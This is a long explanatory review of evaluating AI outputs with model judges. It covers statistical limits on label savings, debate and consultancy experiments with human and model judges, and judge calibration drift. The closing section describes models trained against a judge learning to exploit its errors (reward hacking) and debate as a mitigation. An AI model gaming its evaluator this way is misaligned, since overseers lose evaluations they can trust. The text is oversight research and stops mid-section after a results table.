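In the worked case, the weighted correction nearly doubles the value of the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can more than double that value. A team that needs 1,000 human labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge, however many items the judge labels.

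Adding a judge's verdicts can make a set of trusted labels as useful as a set at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as large, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge matches the trusted labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and a judge gives the right verdict on 900 of the answers. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are right answers that it also rejects. Every answer it accepts is then right, but so are half of the 200 it rejects. The team needs the trusted labels to find out what share of the rejections are justified. The factor in this example is 1.8, and it approaches 2 as the judge and the model both approach perfect accuracy.

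The factor can be much lower. If the judge also errs on every question the evaluated model gets wrong, the factor is at most 1.125, which saves at most about 11% of the trusted labels.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the team picks the items to check uniformly at random. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When judging is easier, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge, the judge can be more accurate than the model under test and the savings can be larger. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4.

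But this is only a ceiling. In the worked case, the judge is wrong on 11% of the claims and people call 25% of them incorrect, so the ceiling is about 4.5. But the actual correlation is 0.69, which limits the factor to 1.9.

Dorner and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for right-or-wrong verdicts except when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of verdicts helped, but the factor only slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the smaller Llama 3 70B. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on their age, and it matters most when a laboratory releases a model that is better than every available judge.

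A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee savings, because a judge that accepts every answer can achieve a high rate when most answers are right. Dorner and colleagues also point out that the limit applies to any cheap source of labels, including poorly instructed crowd workers.

### How Causal Judge Evaluation reached a 14-fold saving

Landesberg's result looks much better. He used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and five systems answered every prompt. Three were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a different system prompt. The fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth was set up to give unhelpful answers.

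The trusted label was a quality score from GPT-5, not from people. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, whose scores cost about a sixteenth as much. Landesberg's method uses GPT-5's scores on 5% of the prompts to fit a curve that converts the cheap scores into predicted GPT-5 scores. It can also adjust for model judges' preference for long answers. With this correction, the judge ordered 99% of the pairs of systems correctly. The total cost was $4.05, compared with $55 for scoring everything with GPT-5.

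Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions of the experiment. In the worked case, the interval of 81.2% to 82.8% missed the corrected estimate for the same reason. With the correction and an allowance for uncertainty in the curve, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Across all sample sizes, the uncorrected scores ordered about 91% of the pairs correctly, against 94% for the corrected ones. But a team can't rely on uncorrected scores to rank models. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reverse the order of models that are all better than the judge itself. Say a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Scored against the judge's answers, A gets 95 and B gets 90, because each question a model gets right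 and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake by the model.

The 14-fold saving and the twofold limit measure different things. Dorner and colleagues compare how many trusted labels a team needs for a given precision with and without a judge. Landesberg compares his method with scoring every answer, which is far more than a ranking may require. For the same $4.05, a team could have bought GPT-5 scores for about 368 randomly chosen prompts from each of the five systems and used no judge. Comparing his method with this option would show whether the judge saved money.

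The 14-fold figure also depends on the prices. If the trusted labels came from people at $4.50 each, the calculated saving would be about 100-fold, although the judge would be no more accurate. The figure assumes that one set of GPT-5 scores can correct the judge for all five systems. With only one system to evaluate, the saving falls to 8.8-fold.

Dorner and colleagues don't allow this sharing, because a judge's bias can differ from one model to the next. Landesberg's results support both positions. The correction from one Llama system worked for three of the others, but it scored the unhelpful system 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. He therefore recommends auditing each new system with 50 to 200 trusted labels. The $4.05 excludes these audits, which he estimates would add 10–20% at first.

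The study provides good evidence that uncorrected intervals are unsafe and that a small sample of trusted scores can fix them, but little evidence about how much human labelling a model judge can replace.

### Choosing which items people check

A team has to decide both how many items people should check and which ones. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share to check when the team chooses items at random:

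share to check = √[(price of a model label / price of a human label) × D / (V − D)]

In the worked case, the average squared difference between the model's labels and the human ones (D) is 0.11, and the variance of the human labels (V) is 0.1875. With human labels at $4.50 each and model labels at $0.0022, people should check about 2.6% of the claims. If a trusted label costs only 16 times as much as a cheap one, as in Landesberg's study, the share rises to 30%. When D is nearly as large as V, the model doesn't help and the team should buy only trusted labels.

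Checking every item with equal probability wastes effort if the team can tell where the model is likely to be wrong. The optimal rule is to check each item with a probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared error, and to always check the most doubtful items. For right-or-wrong labels, the expected squared error is the chance that the model is wrong.

Suppose the model is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 claims and doubtful about the rest, and is wrong on 5% of the confident claims and 35% of the doubtful ones. A random sample of 200 would contain about 160 confident claims and 40 doubtful ones, while the rule selects 120 and 80. Because the rule selects more than a proportional share of doubtful claims, the team has to weight the results to avoid biasing the correction towards them. Each checked confident claim stands for about 67 claims, and each doubtful one for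 25. The weighted result has a standard error of about 2.1 points, down from 2.35 for the random sample, which is about what people would get by checking 250 random claims.

Selective evaluation lets a model that has passed a test judge the claims it is confident about. The team still needs to check some of those claims afterwards. Without those checks, the team can't measure the errors the model makes when it is confident.

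In practice, the gain depends on how well the model's stated uncertainty predicts its errors. On a set of chatbot comparisons, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues reached their target precision with about 40% of the budget that trusted labels alone would have needed. But the trusted label was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap judge was a small model trained to predict such verdicts, the kind of specialised judge that can beat the twofold limit. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing the doubtful items was only slightly better than choosing at random, because the model's stated uncertainty varied little and was often a poor guide to its errors. The team also needs some labels to set up the rule, and the researchers used 200 when they had no similar dataset to learn from.

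Unell and colleagues instead choose items to measure how well a judge agrees with people. In their method, several other models label the full dataset, from which 20 random subsets are drawn. The method picks the subset on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full dataset, and people label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the number of human labels needed by 32.5% compared with a random subset, and in one medical example it saved $1,041.67. The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, but its average error is smaller. The method works only if a subset that is typical of the judge's disagreements with the other models is also typical of its disagreements with people, which is less likely when the models share the judge's mistakes.

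## Do debates improve labels, and can model judges stand in for human ones?

Debate is worth the extra money only if it makes labels more accurate. It takes several model calls, while an ordinary verdict takes one. For one pair of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, labelling a program cost about 1.6 cents when the judge worked alone and 5.9 cents with a full debate.

In early studies, whether debate helped depended largely on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters had a text that the judges could not read. Debate helped both human and model judges, and the humans answered up to 88% of the questions correctly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the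 debaters saw, debate gave little advantage over letting the judge answer alone, and it sometimes lowered accuracy.

### People judging disputed claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already held strong views. They screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. These 68 people judged 121 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles.

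Each human judge gave an initial verdict, spent three rounds with GPT-4o and then gave a final verdict. There were 448 debates between two copies of the model and 448 consultancies with a single copy. The judge could question the models, which could cite reference sources.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
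| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its lead over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but small enough to be due to chance for sceptical ones.

Debate's overall lead of 10 points also depends on the consultant being wrong about half the time. The session counts show that people were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued against the truth. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, they would do as well as they did with debate. Debate is more clearly useful as protection against a bad adviser, since mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates but in 22.9% of consultancies.

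Debate also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their stated probabilities, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. But someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so people were still overconfident after a debate.

### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) used less familiar subjects. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one is that the policy only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the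 false statement. About half the participants started with a false general belief like this one.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose a statement, read a single debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debates but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancies.

The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but the percentages imply that the main debate group had only about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. With 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 68%. The debate group also started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left unusual room for improvement.

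Participants in two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That gain is smaller than the headline figure but comes from more than 300 people. The researchers also tested whether the benefit spread to statements the debate had not covered. For example, after reading about one aspect of supersonic flight, people answered a question about another. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

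Votes improved more than individual judgements. When Carro and colleagues combined verdicts from small groups of people and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence helped show which verdicts to accept. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only 28% of the verdicts.

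### Model judges in the same role

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to model judges. The table shows the results for judges without an assigned belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
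| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models started far ahead of the human participants, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. They had few mistakes to correct, so the paper's title overstates the contrast. Gemma, a much smaller model, had more room to improve and did much worse after the debate.

The researchers told half the model judges to adopt the false general belief and half to adopt the true one, so that some would need correcting. Debate then raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. But the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their answers if the debate gave them strong reasons. Some may have stayed in role instead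 of weighing the arguments.

The results look better for models in the COVID-19 experiments. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about the virus. These judges were right on 78.5% of the claims when the debaters knew their personas and 77.3% when they didn't. Default GPT-4o scored 69.8%, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

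Differences between the studies, including the assigned beliefs and the debaters' evidence, probably explain much of the contrast. Real COVID-19 sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates, so a sceptical persona didn't commit the model to wrong answers, whereas a model told that supersonic aircraft never existed has to reject almost every true statement about them. For evidence, Rahman and colleagues supplied sources that could give the judge new information, while Claude Opus 4.5 relied on knowledge that the other models probably shared.

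The remaining difference is that Rahman and colleagues compared model judges' accuracy after debate only with their accuracy after consultancy, whereas Carro and colleagues also compared it with the judges' earlier answers. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 85% before either procedure, 76.6% after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Debate would therefore look slightly helpful if compared only with consultancy, even though the judge was less accurate after debate than before it.

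### Equal accuracy but different labels

A model judge can be as accurate as people and still be a poor substitute for them in an experiment. Rahman and colleagues reran the human sessions with model judges and counted how often the model and the person reached the same verdict:

| Model judge | Agreement after debate | Agreement after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| With a human persona | 66.1% | 64.7% |

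If a person is right 70.1% of the time, a model is right 69.8% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 58% of yes-or-no claims. The judges agreed on 67.9%, so they made the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. They still reached different verdicts in almost a third of the debates. Because their accuracy was nearly equal, the person was right in about half of those debates and the model in the other half. Whether 67.9% is low depends on how often two people would agree after the same debate.

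Personas made the model more accurate after debates but didn't bring its verdicts closer to people's. They therefore help a team that wants correct labels, but not one that wants to predict how people will respond to a debate. That team needs a model whose verdicts change when people's do.

Carro and colleagues' results show that a poorly chosen proxy for human judges could badly mislead researchers. A researcher who had tested their debates only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that debate does harm. With GPT-5.2, the researcher would have seen a modest benefit, but people gained more than either model. A good result with one model judge therefore doesn't justify using another, and each one needs to be calibrated against people separately.

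### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a computer could check. In each puzzle, a model has to infer a rule from examples and produce the right grid of colours. A model called the proposer wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The experiments compared this debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

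The judge could see the whole problem. The researchers measured its labels with macro F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking in consultancy | Judge did its own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
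| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, the share of verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 16.0% to 8.7%, while the share in which it rejected a correct answer stayed at about 3.5%.

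In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal trace the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection rather than just repeat or dismiss it. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough by itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as accurate as the judge working alone.

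Both conditions held in every successful pairing and failed in every unsuccessful one, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. The figures for checking cover only correct verdicts and come from one model, Claude Opus, which read the judges' explanations. No human reviewers confirmed its assessments. But the fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

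The size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through the code itself, which made the smaller Qwen judge reject too many correct answers in consultancies. With a simpler prompt, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the sounder estimate for this pairing. They didn't repeat the logic experiments with a simpler prompt, so those gains could shrink too.

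A stronger judge further narrowed the gap between consultancies and debates. With the original prompt, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 0.69 in consultancies and 0.83 in debates. The 122-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 and 0.84, a gain of 3.3 points from debate. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain from debate was 1.9 points, which was not significant.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's own score. A team that trusts the stronger model could therefore use the critic's verdict as the label and skip the weaker judge. Debate makes more sense when the team doesn't trust the stronger model and wants a separate judge to inspect its reasons.

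### How one objection changed a verdict

One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A tree is a set of nodes branching out from one root, and a node's subtree contains that node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n.

The judge accepted this program when shown no criticism. It worked through the problem's examples and a simple two-node case, and the program got them all right. But these cases didn't test whether the program rejected every impossible request.

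The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. This occurs in a star, where every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree contains all n nodes and the other n − 1 subtrees contain one node each, so the sum is n + (n − 1).

The judge worked out this minimum for itself and then tried three nodes with a requested sum of 3. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have rejected the input, but it accepted it because 3 is not smaller than 3. The judge changed its verdict to "incorrect", and the hidden tests confirmed this. The program passed only 4 of 10.

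The judge only had to check one lower bound and one small case rather than solve the whole problem. In a failed debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic offered an equally simple check, warning that a program would give the wrong answer for an input of 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for that input. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted it with 99% confidence.

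Judges that do check can also invent errors. In another problem, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the larger Qwen pair's judge overruled them because of a bug that a line of the code already prevented. Critics also wrongly objected to correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of the logic debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates.

### One critique or several rounds

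In the successful pairings, a single critique worked as well as a full debate. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first response gave the same verdict as judges who also read the later speeches. The short version cost 2.1 cents per answer instead of 5.9 cents for the larger Qwen pair, and $0.76 instead of $1.55 for the Claude pair. These figures exclude the cost of producing the answer.

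More argument from the proposer's side was not a substitute for debate. Giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one did not significantly improve its score with the larger Qwen pair, and lowered it by 5.6 points with the smaller pair.

Elasky and colleagues recommend a small trial before a team commits to debates. The team should first check, on answers with known labels, whether the critic classifies them better than the judge does alone. It should then run a few short debates and read the verdicts to see whether the judge tests the objections. If either check fails, further rounds are unlikely to help. Later speeches may still be useful for training debaters, but these experiments did not test that.

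### Debaters who share a model and its evidence

A critic can help even when the judge has the same information, as the tree example shows, but that critic was a stronger model. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel in which no member had an advantage. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. They read the same claim and evidence, judged separately, read one another's arguments and judged again. A fixed rule then combined their verdicts, usually by majority.

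The August 2026 study compared this panel with a single GPT-5 mini judge on 1,950 items from six datasets. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher than the single judge's to 4.4 points lower. Two gains and one loss were statistically reliable, and the other three results were inconclusive. One of the reliable gains has little practical value, because accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.5% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

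Because the panel and the single judge used different models, these figures don't isolate the effect of discussion. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model, the 8.5-point gain became a loss of 1.3 points. A fair test would compare the panel with one GPT-5.5 Chat judge.

In the panel's second round, the agents mostly repeated their earlier arguments, and they couldn't bring in a source that none of them had received. On the dataset with the largest gain, the panel accepted 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single judge, but was no better at rejecting unsupported ones. On another dataset, it rejected more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. These shifts suggest that the panel applied a different threshold for accepting a claim, which helps only if the single judge's threshold was wrong.

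The agents' errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert, which had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.93 across datasets. The average across all three pairs was about 0.67, so by the formula for correlated votes, three agents were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Rewriting their instructions didn't solve this. Of 120 test items, 49 were labelled incorrectly under the original instructions and all seven alternatives.

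Carro and colleagues found similar problems when model judges discussed a debate among themselves. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels that didn't have to agree, a lone dissenting judge gave up a right answer more often (25.8% of the time) than it corrected a wrong one (17.7%).

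Panels of seven judges drawn from several models did better, with discussion raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using different models.

### Debate as quality control

Debates can also expose faults in existing labels. Elasky and colleagues used transcripts of debates about BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, to look for unclear instructions and bad tests. Models read the transcripts along with the tasks and flagged problems in 646 tasks. In one task, a program had to produce a series for 1 to 10 January inclusive. Both debaters produced ten entries, but the test required nine.

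Such faults can make debate look harmful. In an earlier experiment on the uncorrected tasks, judges who read a debate approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the program. The researchers attribute the increase to faulty instructions and tests, so in some cases the judge was right and the reference label was wrong.

Scale AI, which sells labelled data to model developers, uses debate to check answers from people with doctorates. Two models solve the problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, they debate and a third model decides. The company says that debate caught 82% of the wrong answers on a private set of more than 500 difficult questions, compared with 23% for a single model with a large reasoning budget.

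The improvement came with more false alarms. Across the company's tests, the share of correct answers that the system flagged rose by 29 percentage points on average. Half the answers in the test sets were incorrect, so the tests understate how large a problem false alarms would be in normal work. If 90 of 1,000 answers were wrong, debate at the reported rates would catch about 53 more errors than a single model, but it would also flag about 264 more correct answers. Experts would have to review roughly five additional correct answers for each additional error caught.

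Scale AI also reports that the share of items flagged at the final human review fell from 9% to 1% after it added debate to its process. This drop doesn't measure how many good answers the system held back or how many errors the final reviewers missed. In a separate project, the company showed experts hints from the debate while they worked. Only 15% used the hints, and 87% of that group changed a wrong answer to the right one. They may have been the experts most willing to reconsider, so the other 85% might have benefited less.

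## Does a calibration still hold for facts, harder questions and trained models?

A team may calibrate a judge on a few hundred cases and then use it on thousands of others. The judge's error rate may be different on the new cases if the sample recorded people's preferences but the team wants facts, if the new questions or answers are harder, or if someone has since trained a model on the judge's verdicts.

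### From preferred answers to correct ones

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong, and prefer the correct one in 70 pairs. A judge that reproduces every human choice agrees with people perfectly but is only 70% accurate on facts. A judge that always picks the correct answer agrees with people on only 70 pairs. A team that chose the judge with the higher human agreement would therefore choose the less accurate one.

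The 70 is invented, but it is close to one small measurement. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators made 96 comparisons between the answers of two systems and called 39 of them ties. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 59% to 82%. A model judge assigned the correctness scores, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes.

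One reason for the gap is that a confident style hides factual errors, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told five language models to write in different styles, including cautious and authoritative ones. Crowd workers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to check on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

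| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' error rates put the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers'. For authoritative responses, the researchers' rate was 24.6%, 11 times the crowd's 2.2%, while for cautious ones it was less than twice the crowd's. The 300 responses covered five styles, so the differences between the researchers' own rates may be partly due to chance. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither explanation accounts for the gap between the researchers and the crowd on authoritative responses.

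A separate group rated the overall quality of the responses, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. A preference label therefore contains only a little information about accuracy.

Medical advice shows a similar problem. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, May 2025, according to the news site DHInsights), 300 people rated doctors' answers and AI answers that physicians had graded for accuracy. On average, they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

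Ordinary chatbot conversations may also contain few facts to test. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 of them and found only 12 responses with factual claims, because most people had asked for recommendations or discussed feelings, politics or morals. Nine of the 12 responses contained an error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes, and another user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. A judge's success at predicting preferences in such conversations is therefore little evidence of whether it can recognise a false claim.

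People notice some errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine answers as more accurate than fabricated ones in all five conditions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked down research answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. They also preferred fewer citations overall.

A reader can see a mismatched citation on the page, but has to open the source to check whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of votes on chatbots that search the web, irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

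Training model judges on preferences can add errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such judges on pairs in which one answer had extra jargon, vagueness or similar features, and they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that this kind of training improved judges in most cases. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), a new model that scores answers got only 63.8 out of 100 on a test of recognising correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and code, though it still beat several open models.

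### From known cases to new ones

Verified answers avoid the problem with preferences, but a judge trained on them can still lose accuracy when the questions or answers change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair. The main tests used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model was better.

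The answers came from two groups of models. Models in the weaker, mostly older group solved 17% to 26% of the problems on the first attempt, and those in the stronger group solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained three base models with three methods, which gave nine judges for each group of answers.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on weaker models' answers, moved to stronger models' answers | −0.9 to −6.2 |
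| Judge retrained on stronger models' answers, compared with the old judge on those answers | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Retrained judge, compared with the old judge on weaker models' answers | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Either kind of judge, moved from questions in its training data to new ones | −10.2 to +0.6 |

The loss in the first row may arise because a strong model's wrong answers are harder for any judge to catch, or because this judge had not learned from similar answers. The second row separates these causes, because both judges evaluate the same answers and differ only in their training. One Llama judge lost 4.1 points on the stronger models' answers, and retraining gained only 0.3, so harder answers probably caused most of its loss. A Llama judge trained with a different method lost 5.5 points and gained 7.0 from retraining.

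For the last row, both tests used new answers, but only one used new questions. Accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 cases. Measuring a judge on the questions it learned from can therefore overestimate its accuracy by as much as ten points, even if every answer is new.

Singh and colleagues also tried continuing to train each old judge on the stronger models' answers, which takes less work than retraining from scratch. Two of the three judges tested came within a point of their fully retrained versions, and the third remained 3.3 points behind.

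All the models that wrote the answers came out between June 2024 and March 2025, so a two-year-old judge could face a larger change than these judges did. The losses may also differ for a general-purpose model given only a prompt, since it hasn't been trained on a particular set of judged answers.

Even an unchanged judge can become miscalibrated when the mix of cases changes. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes how a judge can be overconfident about answers from its own family of models. Suppose that when a judge reports 90% confidence, it is right 85% of the time on other families' answers and 60% of the time on its own family's. If its own family wrote a fifth of the answers in the calibration sample, the team will correct the 90% to 80%. If that family later writes half the answers, the judge will be right only 72.5% of the time. The paper proposes correcting the judge's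 confidence for many groups at once, including some that nobody has named in advance.

### Questions that people can't answer

Retraining and recalibration both require correct labels for the new cases. Singh and colleagues had them because the problems came with solutions. When a question is too hard for annotators to answer themselves, they have to judge how convincing an explanation is.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers replaced the assistant, without telling them, with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where the participant hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but people's confidence stayed roughly the same. These participants could have checked the video, whereas an annotator facing a research-level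 problem may have no equivalent source to check.

People with some training in the subject can be misled too. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations didn't significantly improve them. The students' confidence didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, so a team couldn't have relied on it to filter out the wrong labels. Confidence was more informative in Carro and colleagues' debates, perhaps because an opponent had challenged the false claim.

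Researchers therefore use questions with known answers as a substitute for hard questions. They hide the answers from the judge and see whether the procedure finds them. This is a good way to discover that a method fails. If a judge can't spot mistakes in mathematics, where each step can be followed, there is little reason to trust it on questions where the reasoning is less clear.

Such tests can also show how quickly accuracy falls as questions get harder. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of the questions most people can answer, 88% of those that need a specialist and 79% of those that specialists often get wrong. The team should expect less than 79% on questions no specialist can answer, but it can't work out from these results how much less. Accuracy might fall gradually, or it might drop abruptly once the arguments are too hard for the judge to follow.

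Checkable questions may also differ in kind from the ones that matter. A mathematics problem has a short final answer, but judging whether a policy reduced crime depends on assumptions that experts dispute. Forecasts are a useful intermediate case because nobody can check them today but events will settle them. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, recommends measuring factual accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration benchmarks instead of raters' approval. However, a team that uses forecasts may wait months for its labels.

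### Before and after training

A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors. The judge's error rate can therefore rise during training even though the judge stays the same. A calibration done before training doesn't measure this rise, because the model that wrote the calibration answers had not yet learned to exploit those errors.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether debate slows this decline. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model to produce answers that a model judge approves. The study trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that solved about two-thirds of the problems itself and was not trained during the study.

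In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, a copy of the model being trained first criticised the solution, and the judge read both. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. A third version rewarded the solver for matching the verified answer, to show what training could achieve without a judge's mistakes. The baseline and debate versions used verified answers only to measure the results.

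| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

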